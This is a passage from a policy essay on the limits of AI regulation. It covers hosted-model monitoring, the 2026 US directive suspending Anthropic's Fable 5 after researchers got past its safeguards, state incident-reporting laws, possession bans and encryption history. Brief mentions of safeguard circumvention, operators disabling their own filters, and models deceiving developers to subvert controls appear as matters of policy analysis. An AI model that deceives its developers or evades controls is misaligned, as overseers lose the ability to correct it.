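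California argued that false videos spread too fast for ordinary remedies. A defamation case can take years, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that voters can't "un-vote" after a deception in the last days of a campaign. Defenders also point out that a label leaves the speech online. These arguments are strongest for a realistic fake released the night before an election, and weaker for laws that cover months of political argument and leave officials or judges to decide what is deceptive. The person depicted in an intimate image can say whether they consented, but no single witness can settle whether a political video is a lie, a joke or fair exaggeration.

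### Places where nobody reports

A removal request has to come from the person depicted or their representative, who may not know that the image exists, especially if it circulates only in an encrypted chat. (Governments have tried to have companies scan encrypted messages, with consequences for everyone's privacy.)

Public sites can be nearly as hard for a victim to monitor. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images that were confirmed to be online. Others appeared on pages that linked their biography to a nudifying tool, or in search results for material that may no longer exist or may never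 have existed.

Shultz and colleagues say that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strongest duties cover only the largest platforms. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removal, while the United States and Britain require it within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act without waiting for victims, search engines to drop seized sites from their results, and app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. A site's operator may be anonymous and abroad, but the site still needs a domain name, a host and usually a way to get paid.

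## What can be seen when a company runs a model?

A company that runs a model for customers can see more of what individual people do with AI than anyone can at any other stage. If it runs an image model, it receives the request first and can refuse it, whereas a social network sees the student's picture only after it exists. The company also knows which account sent the request and often which bank card paid for it.

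### What the operator knows

Ansari examined the documentation of four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) as of May 2026. All four count the tokens in each request and reply, because they charge by the token. They also link each request to an account, which they can slow down or close. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000, so a new customer could not immediately use the model on an industrial scale.

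Comparing accounts can reveal more than examining any one of them. For example, a developer that wants to copy a model by training on its answers may spread its questions over many accounts, each of which looks like an ordinary customer's. The operator can look for the same pattern of questions across all of them.

An account doesn't establish who is typing. Ansari distinguishes the providers' account checks from full know-your-customer checks, and Anthropic asks for identity documents only in certain circumstances. Many customers are businesses that build their own products on the model, so the model's operator sees the business's account but may know nothing about the people who use the business's products.

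The customer's intent is even harder to see. A security engineer and a criminal hacker may use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in some code. Once the reply leaves the operator's machines, the operator can't see whether the customer fixed the flaws or exploited them.

Anthropic deals with this by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests and replies for dangerous content. Users who get past a classifier then tend to reach only the probably harmless content in that margin, but honest programmers have some harmless requests refused.

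### Which controls work against whom

Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing hosted models. Six monitor use, seven verify the records, and seven restrict what the model or its users can do. For fifteen of the twenty, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

That figure measures only whether the technology exists, which is not enough for a regulator. Providers can report how a model did on a safety test, for example, but none of the four providers signs the result in a way that would expose tampering. Cryptographers know how to prove that a company ran the model it claims, without revealing the weights, but for the largest models the proof takes far too much computing to be practical.

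Ansari also rated each of the twenty mechanisms against different adversaries. The table shows how many are adequate against a user, and how many against the company or government running the model.

| Adversary's resources | Adversary is a user | Adversary runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (a state) | 3 | 0 |

The right-hand column is worse because a dishonest operator can falsify the records it keeps and switch off the filters it runs. Against a state that runs a model in its own data centre, Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater who checked the commercial readiness of seven mechanisms gave the same rating for five.

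A regulator could rely on operators to catch many casual abusers, as long as it had another way to check the operators. It could not use the operators' controls to verify a treaty with a government that wanted to cheat.

### The privacy cost of logs

An operator can investigate past misuse only if it has kept the requests. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. OpenAI also lets approved customers have nothing stored. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the requirement had "real costs" with customers.

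People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, so a log of their requests reveals private matters that a record of how much they used the service would not. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and considers it unsettled whether European data-protection law would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement needs.

The rarer misuse is, the more reviewing flagged requests intrudes on innocent people for each attacker found. Suppose one request in a million comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches it but also flags one harmless request in a thousand. Staff who read every flagged request would read about 1,000 from innocent people for each one from an attacker.

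A legislature could limit the damage by making operators keep account details and token counts for a long time but delete the text of requests quickly, and by requiring a court order before officials read any of that text. But investigators would sometimes arrive after the operator had deleted the evidence.

The company also has to decide which requests look suspicious. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that such duties turn companies into gatekeepers whose commercial interests may differ from the public's. Companies will refuse too many requests if they fear penalties, and overlook suspicious ones if they fear losing customers.

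### The directive of June 12, 2026

The most dramatic use of government power over hosted models so far depended on a fact the operator had never recorded. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

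At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. In theory, citizens and lawful permanent residents could still use them.

An ordinary account record does not show which of these groups a user belongs to. A Canadian student in Ohio may pay with an American bank card, and a tourist from Texas may connect from an internet address in Paris. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and the order took effect at once, so the company disabled both models for everybody, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

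*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Every model it later tested, including older and smaller ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the letter gave no specific details of the danger to weigh against it.

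Commerce backed down in two steps. On June 26 it let named organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic could check this condition because it knew which organisations were its customers, and each organisation knew whom it employed. On June 30 Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and fix security risks, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses a larger number of harmless coding requests. Noqta (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

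The episode is good evidence that a duty based on a trait the operator can't see will affect the wrong people. It is weaker evidence that such duties must always fail, because operators can start collecting the missing information. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Under such controls, people might have to show a passport before using a model, even for routine tasks.

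### Is access an export?

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for chip sales to China but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The legal argument depends on what crosses the border. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague a model's weights probably makes such an export. A customer who types a question receives only an answer, not the weights.

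Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds Commerce's position a considerable stretch. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Its rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This exclusion weakens Commerce's probable argument that foreign developers can copy a model by training on its answers. Commerce's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality.

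Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. But that would justify controls on those answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January because export law had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

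Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored access but left the legal question open. An agency doesn't have the authority to stop a company's conduct just because it can see the conduct and is able to stop it.

### Models that only employees use

Customers can test a released model or complain about it, but when a developer uses an unreleased model internally, outsiders may not know it exists. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives examples of what could go wrong. A developer might let a powerful model trade on financial markets, or use a model with hidden faults to build the next model or to watch for intruders on its own network. It might also quietly abolish an internal safety committee.

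Hadfield (2026) observes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that employees bound to secrecy may be the only people who know the answers to some of the most important questions about AI. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in much detail what this requires.

Three American states have passed laws that require insiders to tell the government more. New York's deadline and penalty below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois figures come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

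| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum penalty | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Every year from 2028 |

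California requires large developers to assess whether their internal use of their own models could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois has a similar requirement. The public can't read California's summaries because late amendments, described in *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), removed the assessments from public disclosure.

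This kind of secrecy has a reasonable defence. Hadfield argues that the government needs to understand the technology whether or not the public does, just as a tax office sees accounts that it doesn't publish. A developer may also write more frankly if its competitors can't read the result. But under this secrecy, journalists and researchers can't notice what an understaffed office missed.

The definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the theft of a model's weights counts if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt may therefore have no incident to report under that heading, although a warning would be most useful then. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same wording for theft, but its list of incidents also includes a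 model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, which could reveal some failures before they injure anyone.

### Making the reports believable

A reporting duty works only if the company notices the incident and admits to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that for the smallest of them. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected penalty is $100,000.

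Whistleblowers can raise that chance a good deal, because large companies struggle to keep secrets that many people know. Suppose 50 employees know that their company hid an incident, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

It therefore matters whom the law protects. California's final amendments dropped contractors from its whistleblower protections. The Illinois text defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find the evidence may not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers are trying to automate much of their research. If they succeed, fewer people may be in a position to see such evidence.

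Illinois is the first state to require audits as well. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. An auditor can ask for records that no whistleblower has seen, and can come back the next year to check whether the company fixed a problem.

The audits have two likely weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. The law also lets developers write their own safety frameworks. If the auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its promises, a company that promised little will pass easily. Nobody can yet say how serious these problems are, because the frameworks and audits don't start until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's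 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Hadfield proposes that developers' customers help with enforcement. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, confidentially disclosing their size, training data, tests and known risks. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they hire someone who lacks permission to work. The government would not have to find every unregistered model itself, and it could halt a dangerous registered model by suspending its registration. This would have given Commerce an orderly way to act in June. The proposal would do less about a model that the developer never sells.

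### Uses, models or companies

A dispute about what should trigger a duty underlies these laws. The title of an IEEE Spectrum essay, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, states one position. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome, takes the same position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. It compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes someone who injures another person with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers.

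Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give a more careful argument for focusing on use. One model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts. These uses share technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, but almost no risks. Wang and colleagues accept that these features are easy to measure, but consider them poor proxies for harm and argue that rules built on them end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This directly challenges anyone who would choose a regulatory target because it is visible.

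How much a regulator can see of how AI is used depends on the user. An employer that screens applicants with AI has a name, an address and personnel files, and rejected applicants can complain. An inspector can also test the system on applicants whose suitability is already known. A regulator has none of these ways to observe a person using a model at home.

Use-based rules can also cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. No agency could check millions of such assessments. Users would also struggle to discover that a model had learned during training to deceive people.

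Once a developer releases a model, regulators can clearly identify what a model-based rule applies to. Before release, they usually depend on training compute, and the developer's count is debatable. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs, or the compute that another model used to generate training data. Officials might have to audit a company's training methods just to learn whether the law applied. If dangerous abilities triggered the law instead, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Testing before release is also limited because examiners can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) illustrates.

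Ball and Ramakrishnan would place duties on companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Past spending appears in accounts that auditors already examine, though a company could dispute what counts as AI research, and its plans are harder to check.

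The approach also helps with conduct that outsiders can't see, because once the law has identified the company, it can require records of anything the company does, including its security, its internal use of models and its treatment of staff who raise concerns. The state laws already tend toward this approach, since they put their heaviest duties on large developers of frontier models. Of the three approaches, I think this one gives a regulator the best view of internal deployment.

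Rules that apply only above a research-spending or compute threshold would miss almost all small operators. A website that uses an open-weight model to undress people in photographs may have three employees and spend nothing on research, so neither a $1 billion research-spending threshold nor a compute threshold would cover it. An investigator can still find the site, send it a test picture and record the result, which is enough to enforce a rule against that use.

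## What can the law do about AI use on a private computer?

Investigators can test a public website, but not a model on somebody's laptop. When a person downloads a model, the repository records the transfer. The person's internet provider can see a connection to the repository and a large amount of data, but encryption normally hides which file it was. Someone who copies the model from a friend's memory stick leaves neither trace. Once the model is on the computer, the person can use it without an internet connection.

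People who run an AI model on a private computer can generate text or pictures, adapt the model with new examples, remove its safeguards and keep as many copies as they like. All of this may leave files on the disk, but an officer needs the disk to find them.

The largest models are a partial exception, because running one usually means renting chips from a cloud company. But storing one is much easier. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that developers anywhere may copy Kimi K3, which would fit on a 2-terabyte drive at 4 bits per weight. A ban on possession could therefore cover people who cannot run the model they possess.

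Legislators have nevertheless written laws and bills that would apply inside the home:

| Law or bill | Private acts it would cover | State of mind | Maximum prison term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child sexual abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one | The accused must prove they neither knew nor had cause to suspect | 5 years | Passed in April 2026, not in force in late August |
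| Hawley bill on Chinese AI | Importing AI technology from China | Wilful, for the crime | 20 years | Proposed in January 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait | Recklessness is enough | 20 years | Introduced in September 2026 |

### The British offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a website and a small add-on file both count.

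The offence depends on what the generator was made for. An ordinary image model that could be misused is not obviously covered, while an add-on trained to produce abuse images is. Once prosecutors have shown what a generator is for, owners who say they did not know what they had must prove it, and must also prove that they had no cause to suspect. Owners who say they received the generator without asking for it must prove that, and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

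Police could not use the offence straight away. The Act became law on April 29, but Data Law's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences what is already in force* explains that its offences start in stages and that many still needed regulations before they could take effect. In late August, the official text listed section 72 as not yet in force.

A ban on possession can also obstruct people trying to prevent the harm, since a charity or developer has to possess a generator to test it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that ministers can therefore authorise organisations to hold generators for purposes such as testing what the tools can do.

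### Downloading a Chinese model

In January 2025, days after the Chinese model DeepSeek alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025. The bill would ban imports of any AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Its definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover much ordinary software.

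Senator Hawley's bill borrows its penalties from export-control law, and 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* concluded that someone who knowingly downloaded DeepSeek could face 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both. That reading is plausible, but the bill does not mention downloading, and its definitions do not say what "importation" means for a file. Someone who downloads a copy that an American repository already hosts on an American server may not be importing anything.

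The import ban also does not cover possession or use. A person could download DeepSeek during the 180 days and keep running it afterwards. Only the criminal penalties require a wilful violation, so a user who had never heard of the law might still owe a civil fine.

*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, calls DeepSeek "data-harvesting". This is a reason to worry about the hosted service, which receives what users type, but a copy running offline sends nothing to China. The office also gives an economic reason for the bill, which is to stop Americans from subsidising Chinese innovation. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, reply that the bill, which Congress has not enacted, could damage America's technical lead.

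When officials again discussed restricting Chinese models in July 2026, they mostly had companies in mind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Masnick quotes, threatened to sanction the developers, not the people who download their models. A developer such as Moonshot is easier for a sanctions office to find than an individual user.

### Possessing a system with a dangerous trait

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is aimed mainly at AI companies. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare its prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the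 "corporate death penalty".

The bill also covers private individuals, because no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

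Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the ban would outlaw AI already in use. The first listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. The meaning of "greatly" is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

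Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he talks enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. Prosecutors might leave ordinary users alone, but the wording that Reason quotes does not require them to. A hobbyist with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is good at hacking even after Moonshot's filtering, would seem to possess a system with a listed trait, and a prosecutor would only need to show recklessness.

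The comparison with nuclear weapons reasonably conveys how serious the sponsors think the danger is, but it is less helpful on enforcement. Making a bomb takes scarce materials and large plants that inspectors can look for, while a model is a file that anyone can copy. Training a leading model is closer to the nuclear case because it needs a data centre, but the possession ban would add little there.

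Some people who want stronger regulation also think the proposal goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar himself suggested in November that the next Congress take up a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI). Such a bill could apply to a handful of known companies.

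### What the US Constitution protects at home

American courts have ruled on whether the state may punish people for what they keep at home, but in cases about films and pictures, not AI models. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. The Supreme Court accepted that a state may ban the sale of obscene material, but held that this power "does not extend to mere possession" at home.

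In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed a state to punish a man for keeping four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents at home. Ohio was protecting the children in such pictures, not the viewer's mind. The photographs were a lasting record of abuse, and punishing buyers might shrink the market that funded the abuse.

Neither reason applies directly when no child was involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show children. The ban also covered images that were not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist.

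Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, tested that law. Prosecutors say that he used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make realistic images of young children in sexual situations, and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. A district judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which finds that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of the government's arguments:

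| Government's reason for banning possession | Supreme Court's answer in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Offenders use such images to groom children | The state can't ban material for adults because a child might see it |
| The images encourage abuse | The connection is too remote |
| A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images | If fakes were a perfect substitute, few people would risk making real ones |
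| Realistic fakes make it harder to prove that an image is real | The state can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

The last argument is about proof, and it has become much stronger since 2002. If nobody can tell a photograph from a generated image, anyone caught with real abuse images can claim they are fake. Justice Clarence Thomas foresaw this at the time and thought it might one day justify banning a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. The Seventh Circuit judges had "some misgivings" about following the old ruling, and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

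The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it protects only keeping obscene images of nonexistent children at home, not sending them. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports a case from another circuit in which a jury had convicted a man of receiving obscene anime images. The court answered his First Amendment challenge by saying that the Constitution doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

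Generating images at home does not fit this scheme well, because the person who makes a picture never receives it from anyone. Anderegg still faces the production charge, so someone in his position could go to prison for making an image that he may have a right to keep.

The ruling would help the student in the earlier example less if the classmate were under eighteen. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not rule on images made by altering pictures of real children, but said that they "implicate the interests of real children". The Seventh Circuit did not have to rule on them either.

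### How police come to search the computer

Anderegg's case began in October 2023, when Meta, which owns Instagram, reported a direct message containing apparent abuse images to the national clearing house for such reports. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and obtained a warrant to search his home and devices. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them child sexual abuse material, according to The Independent. He had also explained to the minor how he made the images, so his messages were evidence of what he had done in private.

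Other cases begin with cloud storage. *USA v. Peter Braun*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, describes how Microsoft and Google compare users' files with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly generated image matches none of these fingerprints, but storing a known image with one of these companies can lead police to a computer that also contains generated ones.

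A possession offence is therefore usually an additional charge against someone who has already attracted attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have an illegal generator. Of these, 1,000 also send images to others or store known ones online, and police search 300 of them. The other 9,000 do neither, and police search nine of them for unrelated reasons. The chance of discovery is 30% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. If the sentence is five years, a careful private user's expected sentence is less than two days. Of the 309 people caught, 300 had done something else that led police to them.

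In this example, the ban mostly adds punishment for conduct that was already visible. It would probably do little to discourage the other 9,000, because the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. It would let prosecutors act in the nine remaining cases, and someone tempted to share an image later could face a heavier penalty for being careless.

The British offence could have a larger effect on suppliers, who must advertise to find customers. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that it applies to companies as well as individuals. Directors who consent to a company's offence commit it too. An internet company that stores a generator for a user is not liable if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A police officer who finds a generator on a repository can therefore give the host a strong reason to delete it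 by emailing the host about it. This part of the law works much like a duty on hosts, though it is in the same section as the ban on private possession.

Law-abiding firms comply even with bans that nobody could enforce against individuals. If the Hawley bill passed, a bank's lawyers would tell it to stop using DeepSeek, because the bank has auditors, employees who might report it and a licence to lose. A hobbyist who had downloaded the same model would face almost no risk of being caught. Keeping American businesses away from Chinese AI may be Hawley's main aim. If the aim is to stop misuse, though, the ban would mainly affect the users least likely to misuse AI.

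### Arguments over an offence that nobody can see

Defenders of possession offences can accept nearly all of this. Most crimes inside the home are hard to detect, and few people would legalise them for that reason. The law establishes that the conduct is wrong and lets officers who find a generator by chance take it away. It also makes open sale difficult. Without an offence of supplying generators, a seller could advertise one with instructions and argue that only the buyers had broken the law.

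These arguments are strongest for the British offence, which covers only tools made for one purpose. But open sale is observable, so a legislature could get most of that benefit by banning supply alone. A ban on possession has to be justified by the chance discoveries and the moral judgement.

Critics worry that if many people break a law and police can find very few of them, who gets charged will depend on tips, grudges and who is already under investigation. The danger increases with the number of people who break the law. A ban on tools that generate abuse images criminalizes a small group whom most people would want the police to investigate. A broad ban on Chinese models could cover students, programmers and pensioners, and officials could use it to charge people they disliked.

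A download ban would also change what police can do with ordinary records. At present, a repository log entry showing that someone downloaded a popular model is not evidence of a crime. If the download were illegal, the same entry could support a warrant to search the person's home. Police would still miss everyone who copied the file from a friend, and legislators might then face calls for software that scans every computer for prohibited models. That software would also have to recognise altered copies, which file fingerprints miss.

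### Abuse images and ordinary private use

Many people who would object to searches of private computers for Chinese language models support severe penalties for keeping photographs of child abuse. The two offences are equally hard to detect, so difficulty of detection can't explain why people view them differently.

One difference is whether the conduct harms anyone. A photograph of abuse harms the child in it for as long as it circulates, and a buyer helps to pay for the next photograph. A person who runs a language model at home to draft letters harms nobody. Generated images fall between these cases. The adult classmate in the earlier example is a real person who did not consent, although pictures that never leave the student's computer do less harm than published ones. An image of an invented child has no such victim, unless somebody trained the generator on photographs of real abuse.

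Whether private viewing leads to abuse of other children remains disputed. The Seventh Circuit reviewed the research in a footnote to its Anderegg opinion and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in a 2021 study that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. This figure is weak evidence that possession causes such conduct. Police often find possessors because of something else they did, so people with other offences will be overrepresented among those convicted.

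Misuse of a model is also harder to prove than possession of a photograph of child abuse. An officer who finds such a photograph on a computer usually needs to know little about the owner's plans, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to keep it. A general-purpose model on the same computer is identical to the copies that programmers and illustrators use, so the officer would have to read the owner's prompts and documents to find out how it was used. A ban on possessing such a model would remove the need for that evidence, but it would treat every owner as an offender.

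## What did attempts to control encryption achieve?

Governments have been trying for more than thirty years to control encryption, another kind of software that people can copy and run at home. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message may see who wrote to whom and when, but it can't read what they wrote.

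Police who want the contents of an encrypted message must get them from one of the devices, or get the company behind the device or the service to change its design. Western governments have mostly pressed companies to change the design. The history of encryption is therefore mostly evidence about pressure on visible companies, and only occasionally about rules against what people do in private.

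### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Blaze (2011), who worked in AT&T's research laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the US government worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency hurriedly designed the Clipper chip to replace the device's encryption, and officials persuaded AT&T to use the chip.

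Clipper relied on key escrow, in which the authorities keep a spare key. When two Clipper devices connected, they first exchanged a data field containing the key for that call, locked with a second key unique to the chip. Two government agencies each held a share of the second key. Police with a wiretap would record the field, get both shares, unlock the call's key and decode the call.

No law made anyone use Clipper, and Americans could legally encrypt their calls however they liked, so the government relied on inducements. Products with Clipper could be sold abroad, while other strong encryption needed an export licence that was hard to get. The government also promised to buy the devices. According to a planning document published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), the order was for 9,000 units for about $9 million.

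Each Clipper chip checked the other side's compliance by decoding a call only after it had received a valid field. But Blaze found in 1994 that the validity test relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a simple program could try fields at random until the other chip accepted one. That field would look correct but contain no usable key, and police would discover this only when they tried to decode the call.

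Few people had a reason to cheat, because few bought the product. AT&T was the only company that ever sold one. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note accompanying a photograph of the device, says that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. The chip was defunct by 1996. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow finally failed because the industry warned that it would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad.

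Officials could hardly have asked for a more visible target than one chip manufacturer and one telephone company. Clipper failed on Kraakman's third condition for gatekeepers, since anyone with something to hide could choose another product. (Critics of proposed location checks on AI chips compare them to Clipper.)

### Export limits on strong encryption

American law treated encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it freely at home but needed a licence to export it, as did anyone who offered free encryption software for download. For mass-market products, officials generally approved only keys of 40 bits or fewer.

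A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one such key in eight days on borrowed machines. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values, too many for anyone to search.

The rule had a large effect on software companies, whose compliance was easy to see. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad, and anyone could check which one they had. Blaze says the threat of prosecution was enough to discourage the industry from building strong encryption into its products and standards.

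The controls had much less effect on individuals. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could export without a licence. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version by scanning printed pages.

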